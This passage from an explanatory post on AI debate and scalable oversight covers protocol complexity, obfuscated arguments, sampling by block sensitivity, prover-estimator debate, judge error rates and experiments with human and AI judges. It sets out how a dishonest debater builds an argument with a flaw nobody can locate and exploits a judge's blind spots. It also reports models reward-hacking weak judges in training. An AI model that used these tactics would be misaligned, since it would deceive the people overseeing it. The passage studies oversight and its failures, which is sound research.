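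In general, T steps that each expand into T human-judgeable steps make T × T = T² steps in all. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice would have to write out every one. In a two-level debate, she expands only the step that Bob disputes, so she writes about 2T. Bob then picks a step of the expansion for the judge to check. The post extends the idea to a series of debater oracles, each able to answer questions that break down into steps for the next weaker one. With k levels of T steps each, Alice writes about kT steps, while the full version has T^k. For T = 1,000, the numbers are:

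| Levels | Steps Alice writes | Steps in the full version | Human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | at most 1 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 million | at most 1 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 billion | at most 1 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1 trillion | at most 1 |

The extra levels don't reduce the number of verdicts the judge gives, because the 2023 protocol already needed at most one. They don't shorten the search for the disputed step either, because naming one step in a million takes 20 bits, the same as naming one in a thousand twice. Only the debaters have less work to do, but this could determine whether a debate is possible at all, since no AI system could write out a trillion steps for a single answer.

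Bob must be able to find the wrong step in the short argument before Alice expands it. If the debater oracle can answer for all 1,000 steps, he can check them with 1,000 queries. If it answers "I don't know" for ten of them, he can expand those ten himself in 10,000 steps. But if it can't answer for any of them, he may have to work through all one million steps, the work the two-level debate was supposed to avoid.

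## Flaws the debaters cannot locate

A dishonest debater can exploit Bob's difficulty with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know it has one. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, even under rules that stopped them from dodging questions or changing what their words meant.

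Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime. Finding its prime factors is far harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that the number has no prime factors. She picks a number X and splits her claim into two subclaims, that no factor lies below X and that no factor lies above it. She chooses X so that the two subclaims look about equally likely to be true.

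Bob knows that at least one of the claims is false, but he can't say which. If he could always tell which interval contains a factor, he could factor the number by repeatedly halving that interval, in at most about 2,000 rounds.

Bob can offer his own argument, a proof that the primality test works. But Alice can reply that she's sure it contains a mistake and can't say where. The judge then has two long arguments and the same complaint about each. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and nearly every step in Alice's is too.

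Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about primality are much easier to find than factors, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts for more than his failure to find a factor. In their physics debates, the honest side had no similar explanation to give.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is substantial enough to support their answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or relying on a large number of false claims that nobody has challenged.

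A version in formal logic produces exactly the tree in the running example. To defend a false claim G, Alice picks an unrelated statement B that is as likely to be true as false, and splits G into two subclaims:

1. If B is true, then G is true.
2. If subclaim 1 is true, then G is true.

Together these establish G. Since G is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. If Alice later splits a true subclaim, both parts are true. After ten rounds she has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false. If she used a new, independent statement for each split, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

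Barnes and Christiano could build trees with hidden flaws for all the physics questions they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every node.

An honest argument can look very similar to one with a flaw the debaters cannot locate. Researchers sketched two honest trees, and one had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. If an argument has 60 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 55%.

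One reader suggested that Bob could start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. But Bob may not be able to explain his suspicion to a layperson. For example, an expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems may simply feel that one approach will get messy and another won't.

### What guessing costs the judge

If Bob can only guess, each debate about the running example has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the false leaf. A 95% chance of catching Alice requires 3,067 debates, each with one verdict. At two minutes per verdict, that is about 102 hours, while judging all 1,024 leaves takes about 34 hours. Guessing is slower because Bob may lead the judge to the same leaf more than once.

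The reduction in the judge's work from following one path and the bounds of about log n bits therefore both depend on Bob being able to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. They add that if people can check that many steps, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human check every line.

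With realistic debaters, the set of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to the complexity class MA. In MA, one side writes a proof of polynomial length and the judge checks it in polynomial time, using random choices.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one way Bob could counter Alice in the factoring example. He multiplies two large primes he has chosen, shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks whether a factor lies in some interval. If the copy claims to know and answers wrongly, Bob can prove the error because he knows the factors. This would show that Alice's confident answers about the original number are guesses.

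The trick requires Bob to make up problems that look just like the real ones and to know their answers, which isn't always possible. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble an input into a short string, making up a puzzle together with its answer is too hard. The post does not identify a general condition under which the method works.

### Measuring how fragile a claim is

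Bob may have to guess. Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, to measure how good his guesses can be.

Suppose Alice answers a claim and its q subclaims, and her answer to the claim is wrong. Some of her answers to the subclaims must also be wrong, and correcting them all would change the answer to the claim. A set of subclaim answers is a sensitive block if flipping all of them changes the answer to the claim. Alice chooses the block where she hides her errors, and Bob checks one subclaim at random, with probabilities he chooses. If both play optimally, he finds an error with probability 1/ρ. So ρ is low if changing the answer to the claim requires errors in a large share of the subclaims.

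To find the best probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t_i and solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

Minimise t_1 + t_2 + … + t_q, subject to

- t_i ≥ 0 for every subclaim i
- the sum of t_i over the subclaims in B is at least 1, for every sensitive block B

The minimum is ρ. Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one from any given sensitive block.

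Alice's side of the problem is another linear program, which Li and colleagues use as the definition of ρ. She gives a weight w_B to each sensitive block:

Maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks, subject to

- w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B
- the sum of w_B over the blocks that contain i is at most 1, for every subclaim i

If Bob's opponent puts her errors in block B with probability w_B/ρ, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ, so Bob has at most a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong one. The two linear programs have the same optimum by strong duality.

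Under the rule "all must be true", if all q subclaims are claimed to be true, a single error overturns the claim. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q. Bob can do no better than picking each subclaim with equal probability.

The same rule is far less fragile if Alice says the claim is false. She must then mark at least one subclaim as false. If her answer is wrong, every subclaim is true, so any subclaim she marked false is an error that Bob can pick, and ρ = 1. An honest Alice can defend "this contract has a fault" along a single path if she knows where the fault is, but defending "this contract has no faults" takes much more work.

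A majority rule with two thirds claimed true gives a ρ of about 4. In the example of the 99 papers, the claim can be false only if at least 17 of the 66 papers are bad, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use the exact fractions, two thirds divided by one sixth.

Suppose Alice claims that the majority of three subclaims is true, and that all three are true. For the majority to be false, at least two of her three answers must be wrong. Each subclaim gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ = 1.5. Bob picks each subclaim a third of the time, so he finds an error with probability at least 2/3. If Alice claims that only two of the three are true, a single error can make the majority false, and ρ rises to 2.

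### Sampling subclaims by weight

Li and colleagues' protocol uses these weights at every level of the tree. The parties agree beforehand on the highest ρ they will accept.

1. Alice answers the main claim.
2. She breaks it into q subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't combine to give her answer above, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for this step. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
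4. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random according to the weights, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the leaf. Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

If ρ is limited to 4, Alice may rest a claim on 66 of 99 papers but not on 65. With only 65 papers, 16 errors would be enough to overturn the claim, so ρ would be 65/16, or about 4.06.

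Bob only has to understand how Alice's answers combine. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, whereas in the 2018 debates he had to find a false one himself. An honest Alice has to do more, because she needs a breakdown with low ρ at every step and must be able to answer every subclaim she lists. If she can do this, she never loses. In a tree of width 99 and depth 3, she has to give 297 answers in each debate.

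Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer and breaks no rules. The subclaims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would change her answer above. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and the total of all the weights is at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a subclaim that she answered wrongly. The same reasoning applies at the next level, and at each level after that. After d levels, the chance that her answer is still wrong, so that the human verdict contradicts it, is at least

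1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^(−d)

One debate may therefore have only a small chance of catching her. But an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. After k debates, the chance of missing a false answer is at most (1 − ρ^(−d))^k. Running ρ^d × ln n debates reduces this chance to about 1/n or less, so Li and colleagues give the number of repetitions as O(ρ^d log n). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, about 885 debates reduce it to at most one in a million.

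| Rule at every step | Width | Depth | Leaves | ρ | ρ^d | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 | 3,067 |
| Majority of three, all claimed true | 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 1.5 | 58 | 172 |
| Majority of 99, two thirds claimed true | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| Majority of 99, 50 claimed true | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |

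For the two-thirds majority, a full check would need 99^3 = 970,299 leaf verdicts, compared with 4^3 = 64. At two minutes each, 191 verdicts take a little over six hours. There is no saving in the running example, because 2^10 = 1,024 is also its number of leaves. In that example, choosing a subclaim by weight is the same as picking a leaf at random.

### What the lower bound counts

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no protocol can do much better than this without more information about how people judge. In the running example, the reasoning is the same as for a judge who reads bits at random. If a checker asks about m of the 1,024 leaves, there is some leaf that it asks about with probability at most m/1,024, and Alice can hide her error there.

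The general proof uses Alice's weights to hide errors at every level in the same way. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question, a checker that asks m questions has an advantage of at most m/ρ^d in telling a true root from a false one. To be right 95% of the time, it must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. That is 922 questions in the running example and 58 for three levels with ρ = 4.

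The bound counts Bob's queries to the human-judgement oracle together with the judge's, so these numbers aren't counts of human verdicts. In the theory of debate, a debater's query to the oracle represents a prediction of what a person would say. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* doesn't count those predictions towards the human workload.

Li and colleagues don't prove it, but we can infer that Bob could do the search himself if he predicts human verdicts well. He would play out the sampled debates with Alice, predict the verdict at each leaf, and bring the judge only a leaf he expects to fail. The judge would then give one verdict. In the running example, Bob would make around a thousand predictions, so the work would shift to the machines.

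His predictions would have to be very accurate. If he wrongly expected 1% of the sound leaves to fail, he would have about ten false alarms alongside the one real flaw, and the judge might have to give eleven verdicts. The bound would still apply to Bob, who could search a thousand leaves but not the intervals in which a factor of RSA-2048 might lie.

Li and colleagues suggest that going further would mean no longer treating human judgement as a black box. Other results in complexity theory gain a great deal by using the internal structure of a computation, but applying them here would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement, which they consider implausible.

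### An opponent who gives probabilities

Another way to deal with obfuscation is to let Bob say he doesn't know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol based on this idea in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the full theory in *Avoiding Obfuscation*. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of answers is. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. At the end, a person judges a leaf. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses that amount if she didn't.

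Suppose one of the 1,024 leaves in the running example is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true. He gives each half of the contract 50%, each quarter 75%, and so on, down to 1,023 in 1,024 for each leaf. These estimates are all consistent with exactly one false leaf.

Alice says his estimate for the leaf is too low. If the leaf is true, as it nearly always is, she gains 1/1,024 of a point. If it is the one false leaf, she loses 1,023/1,024 of a point. Her average gain is zero. Under the old rules, she would have won 1,023 debates out of 1,024 with the same argument.

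Now suppose the contract is sound and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Every leaf is true, so Alice gains 1/1,024 each time. The two cases that looked the same to the judge now have different average payoffs, but the difference is tiny.

Bob could also give inconsistent estimates at different levels of the tree. To prevent this, the protocol compares his new estimates in each round with his previous one and rewards Alice for predicting the direction of any inconsistency. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so her gain when Bob finally contradicts himself outweighs her earlier losses.

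Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable breakdown can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers only a share s of the questions correctly, a suitable Bob can hold her average reward to at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is an allowance he can shrink by doing more work. The gap between always being right and always being wrong is therefore 1/ρ^(d+1) minus η. Ignoring η, the gap is 1/2,048 in the running example and 1/256 for three levels with ρ = 4.

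The estimator's cost grows at most in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and each step may call on Alice's strategy. For the reward to be informative, η has to be well below the gap, so dividing by η² multiplies the cost by at least ρ^(2(d+1)). That is more than four million in the running example. For the 99 papers, the factor 2^(3q) is 2^297, so the estimator could never consider them all in one step. In the newer protocol, Bob can use a simple formula for the weights of a majority vote, however many papers there are.

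The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but doesn't provide a practical way to find him. It constructs him by repeatedly adjusting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which nobody could do in practice because the adjustments require the right answers. Developers would have to rely on training to produce him, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

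This Bob also needs Alice to settle on a strategy first, and his guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues improve on both points with a Bob who can follow the same procedure against any Alice and on every individual question.

The first version of the prover-estimator result contained an error in its main theorem. The theorem requires a breakdown to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim above them changes with probability at most ρε. This is equivalent to having a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ. The first version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on how other subclaims turned out. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

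The correction also matters for work that had already relied on the protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system is safe. It assumes a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and it names stability as the condition for avoiding them.

### Spot checks without an opponent

If an argument can tolerate many errors, random checks may be enough without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system, the prover, which has to convince a checker. This method does not assume that two systems are equally capable or that one of them will tell the truth.

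They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers from the oracle are wrong. The most efficient of their protocols for this case has three stages:

1. The prover works through the whole computation, predicts every human answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. She can't change an answer later without breaking the cryptography.
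2. She gives a short proof that a list with this fingerprint leads to the result she claims.
3. The checker picks 2/ε places in the list at random. She reveals those answers, and a person checks them.

If more than a share ε of her answers are wrong, the chance that the checker misses them all is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. More checks reduce that chance further.

With 66 of 99 papers claimed to be supportive, the result survives up to 16 wrong answers, so ε is about 0.16 and the checker needs 13 verdicts. For a 95% chance of catching a false claim, Bob needs 16 verdicts if he samples uniformly from all 99 papers, but 11 if he samples only the papers that Alice calls supportive. Uniform sampling uses some verdicts on the other papers, where an error wouldn't help her. This waste grows with the depth of the tree. In the three-level tree with ρ = 4, a 95% chance takes about 590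 verdicts with uniform sampling and 191 with sampling by weight.

In the running example, a single wrong answer can change the result, so ε must be below 1/1,024 and the formula requires more than 2,048 verdicts. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single prover can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle, and they attribute this limit to the same kind of fragility.

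They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. That protects against a careless verdict, but it doesn't help find one false clause among 1,024. If three people judged each leaf, there would be 3,072 answers, and Alice could hide a bad clause by misreporting two of them. The list would tolerate only one wrong answer, and the formula would require 6,144 checks. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the extra level would likewise raise ρ^d from 1,024 to 1,536.

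The prover must still compute every answer before she can commit to the list. The computation must also be a program fixed from the start, while in debate Alice can decide how to break down a claim as she goes. The guarantee holds only against dishonest provers with realistic computing power, although Chen and colleagues have slower protocols without this limit.

They also have a protocol that needs only one query, no matter how fragile the computation is. It requires the oracle to follow a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula in which one random test reveals almost any error. A database can be encoded this way, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

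### Arguments that need every step

These protocols all work best on robust arguments, but many sound arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof usually fails if any one step fails, so ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level. If Alice can find only fragile ways to break down a true claim, she will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this makes prover-estimator debate less useful but not less safe, because a suitable Bob can still restrain a dishonest Alice when stability fails.

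They also argue, as do Li and colleagues, that fragile arguments shouldn't rest on fuzzy human judgement. If a person judges each leaf correctly 99.9% of the time, they have only a 36% chance of getting all 1,024 leaves of a sound contract right, so a full check would probably reject the contract by mistake. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking debaters for machine-checked proofs in Lean and keeping debate for claims that depend on softer evidence.

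This is a good answer for mathematical proofs and for questions such as whether a drug works, where many separate studies bear on the conclusion. It may also work for software if Alice is willing to supply evidence. In the code review example, Bob can ask for tests that overlap enough that the case still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

The contract is harder because its clauses need human judgement and one bad clause can still ruin it. Alice could defend a more robust claim, such as "no more than ten of the 1,024 clauses are faulty". If that claim is false, at least eleven clauses are faulty, and if Alice has said that every clause is fine, 278 verdicts on randomly chosen clauses give a 95% chance of catching an error. But the client wanted no faulty clauses, and any of the ten that this claim allows could cost millions.

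Alice can't always avoid this problem by rewriting her argument either. Mathematical encodings can spread any claim over a great deal of independent evidence, which would make it stable. Irving points out that the theory therefore also requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims. Without that requirement, such encodings would make every argument look robust in theory.

Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. For those decisions, they thought researchers could instead look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking each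 answer through debate.

There is little evidence yet about how often AI debaters would produce obfuscated arguments in practice. Irving says later experiments on scalable oversight, with or without debate, have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to bring out such arguments.

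## Judge errors, experiments and training budgets

A judge who is right about each leaf 99% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake in a full check of the running example. If errors on different leaves are independent, the chance that all 1,024 leaf verdicts are right is 0.99^1,024, or about 0.003%. On average, the judge gets about ten leaves wrong.

Since one rejected clause fails the whole contract, nearly every contract would fail, flawed or not. A second judge who reviews only the rejected clauses would help a lot. For a sound contract, this takes about ten extra verdicts and leaves a 10% chance that both judges reject the same clause. Both judges would still reject a faulty clause 98% of the time.

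In a debate the judge gives a verdict on one leaf, so a 1% error rate means that the wrong side wins 1% of the time, but only if the errors are random.

### Random slips and blind spots

A random error is one that the judge probably wouldn't repeat, such as misreading a date when tired. A systematic error is one that the judge makes every time the same question comes up. Either kind can produce a 1% error rate on randomly chosen leaves.

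Suppose each true leaf has an independent 1% chance of being a blind spot that always looks false to the judge. A sound contract then has about ten blind spots. If a dishonest Bob can predict the judge's verdicts, he can lead the debate to one of them and win. Alice is safe only if the tree has no blind spots, and the chance of that is again 0.003%.

A dishonest Alice can also exploit blind spots if she wrote the contract and can choose where to put the flaw. If the judge would overlook 1% of possible flaws, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them among 300 candidates. She doesn't need to ask the judge 300 questions if she can predict the answers, and training rewards her for learning to predict them.

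If an honest Alice knows that the judge will get a leaf wrong because of a misconception, she can try splitting that leaf into smaller claims that the judge gets right. This makes the tree deeper, and it doesn't help if the smaller claims depend on the same misconception.

### Asking more than one person

If errors are random and independent, several people can vote on each leaf. The table shows the effect of a majority vote when each person is wrong 1% of the time.

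| Votes per leaf | Chance that the majority is wrong | Verdicts for 1,024 leaves | Chance that all 1,024 results are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,024 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,072 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5,120 | 99% |

A fixed number of votes wastes effort on easy leaves. It is more efficient to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of the other. If each person is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

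p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, a full check of the leaves takes about 3,135 verdicts on average and has a 99.9% chance of getting every leaf right. That is only 2% more than three votes on every leaf.

But voting doesn't remove shared errors. If everyone gets the same 0.5% of leaves wrong, about five of the 1,024 results will be wrong however many people vote, and the chance of getting them all right is at most 0.6%. When most people lean towards the wrong answer, more votes make the result less likely to be right. If only 40% of people would answer a question correctly, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and 2% of the time when a lead of ten is required.

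In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting to complete a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed a single move, and the system kept making calls for that move until one answer was three votes ahead.

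The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of getting all 1,024 steps right, and a lead of four is enough for a million steps. The total number of votes grows slightly faster than the number of steps, because longer tasks need more votes on each step. Voting at every step makes a full check reliable without shortening it. At two minutes each, the three million or more votes in this experiment would take a person about 50 years of full-time work.

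The task was also unusually well suited to voting. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply a known rule to the current position of the disks. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got a step wrong both times. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict. The researchers reduced these correlated errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind such answers had often gone wrong. They note that even one step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

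### When there is no single right answer

People may disagree about a leaf without anyone making a mistake, as when raters differ over whether a study has a clear flaw. In the version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 debate protocol for uncertain judgements, Alice estimates the probability that a person would say yes. The protocol then uses a shared random number to choose an answer. To generate it, Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol keeps the fractional part of the sum. The result is random if either of them picked at random. If it is no greater than Alice's estimate, the answer is yes, and the computation continues.

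When Bob objects to an estimate and people have to vote, the number of votes needed depends on how much small errors change the final outcome. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the outcome by less than Kδ. Under the theorem, debate for such a computation needs a number of human verdicts proportional to K², however many steps the computation has.

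The number of answers the judge needs grows with the square of K because of sampling error, as in an ordinary poll. Estimating a share to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 answers, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 10,000. If K is ten times larger, Alice's estimate must be ten times more accurate, so the judge needs a hundred times as many answers.

If the outcome depends on a majority of 1,023 answers and people say yes to each question two thirds of the time, K is about 5, and it stays below 6 however many questions there are. In the running example, if people are certain that every leaf is true, K is about 1,024, because small doubts about every leaf add up. K² is over a million, a thousand times the number of leaf verdicts in a full check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem saves verdicts only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the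 number of steps.

The theorem is useful for comparing computations but not for choosing a sample size. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, and it guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Choosing the constants more carefully could reduce the number of answers, and repeating the debate would raise the guaranteed win rate.

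It also treats the average human answer as correct. If nearly everyone overlooks the same flaw in a study, an honest Alice must predict that they will overlook it. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can still work when people give wrong answers to some fixed set of questions.

### Early experiments with human judges

How often judges make mistakes, and whether they make the same ones, are empirical questions. Ought's 2020 film-review experiment compared three sizes of argument: a claim alone, a claim with quotes for and against it, and a claim with subclaims that each had their own quotes. The largest arguments averaged about four steps.

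Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. After seeing the results, the researchers chose the scoring rule that worked best at each depth. With these rules, they classified 28 of 51 claims correctly without evidence, 33 of 51 with quotes, and 34 of 49 with subclaims and quotes. Using subclaims and quotes took about 32 verdicts per claim, compared with seven for quotes alone. Ought warned that the results don't show whether the extra level made a real difference.

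The judges disagreed widely about individual steps. Their average confidence in most steps was above 50%, even when the expert had written a false claim. Averaging more opinions would reduce the effect of the disagreement but not this shared tendency to believe what they read. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the doubters, for example by using the score that a quarter of the judges fell below. The results depended heavily on how they combined the scores. Three plausible rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% for the largest arguments.

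In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested debate on questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotes from it. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge decided when to end the debate. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge talked to one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

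| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Information gained per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits |

These bits measure how much the judge learned, not how much they read. A judge who begins at 50:50 and ends up certain of the right answer gains one bit. The average is low partly because judges who confidently chose the wrong answer lost many bits. Judges in debates reached 84% accuracy while seeing only 3.5% of the story on average.

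The errors in the debates include both slips and weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played on a false intuition. In a third of these debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. The honest debater also failed to use important evidence in 46% of them. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round before they stop, which would add some work but might prevent many mistakes.

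Both experiments predate current AI systems. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is not a significant difference. The AI debaters often repeated quotes and responded poorly to each other, so this result is weak evidence about debates between stronger systems.

### Human judges and stronger debaters

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They collected 507 decisions from people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and picked again.

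Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. This is encouraging evidence that debate can change mistaken beliefs, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a weak source of training data. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a majority vote would need about 115 judges per question to be right 95% of the time.

The study also tested a proposal by Voudouris and colleagues to use varied juries to protect against systematic errors. Panels had three to seven members. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any human method in the study. None of the voting or discussion methods significantly improved panels of AI judges, even with more judges.

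Discussion sometimes made the problem worse. In panels of similar judges, members in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in varied panels. Differences between judges may therefore matter more than the number of judges, at least when they talk to each other.

Single AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues didn't give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop was not statistically significant. Both models were much more accurate than the human judges, but they also started with much better answers.

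### More rounds and deeper critiques

Several recent experiments vary the length of the exchange, which comes closer to testing what happens as an argument gets deeper. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

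An extra round of debate may be more useful once the debaters have been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge either saw only the proposed solution or also saw a critic, trained from the same model, argue that the solution was wrong. When the judge was weakened further, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner, but another round of debate made up for this.

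The experiment also shows why repeated votes don't stop an opponent from exploiting a judge's systematic errors. The judge voted eight times on every solution, and the average was the reward. Without a critic, the model found errors that the judge repeated across all eight votes, so the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

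With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer checker instead of a judge. But in early runs the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's tendency to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

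Other results suggest that a few rounds are enough for some tasks. In a pilot on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the improvement came by the fourth round, though the three AI agents voted among themselves and had no separate judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* asked people to judge answers, critiques, and critiques of critiques. On one set of mathematics questions, their accuracy rose from 53% when judging critiques to 56% when judging critiques of critiques. On an English test, people took an average of 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes at the deepest level of critique.

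None of these experiments measures the logarithmic growth that the theory predicts. They vary the number of rounds or critiques, while the questions stay about the same size. The theory describes how the judge's workload grows with the size of the question, assuming the debaters still find the flaw. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list testing this prediction with real language models as an open problem.

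A direct test could use trees with 16, 256 and 4,096 leaves of similar difficulty, each with at most one false leaf. Under cross-examination, the judge should need to read 7, 11 and 15 bits. The researchers would also have to measure accuracy and the time per verdict. If judges of larger trees read only a little more but took ten times as long to understand the disputed step, or made many more mistakes, the bit count would reflect little of the added difficulty.

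### How many verdicts a training run needs

Training multiplies the cost of each debate. The total number of human verdicts is

V = D × h × r × v

where

- D is the number of debates in the training run
- h is the share of debates that people judge
- r is the number of repetitions, whether these are extra raters or extra debates about a fragile argument
- v is the number of verdicts in each debate.

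Suppose a run has a million debates, people judge 1% of them, and three people judge each of those, giving one verdict each. The total number of verdicts is then V = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 3 × 1 = 30,000. At two minutes per verdict, this takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. At ten minutes per verdict, it takes 5,000 hours. If each person instead did a full check of the running example each time, v would be 2,047 and the total would be over 61 million verdicts.

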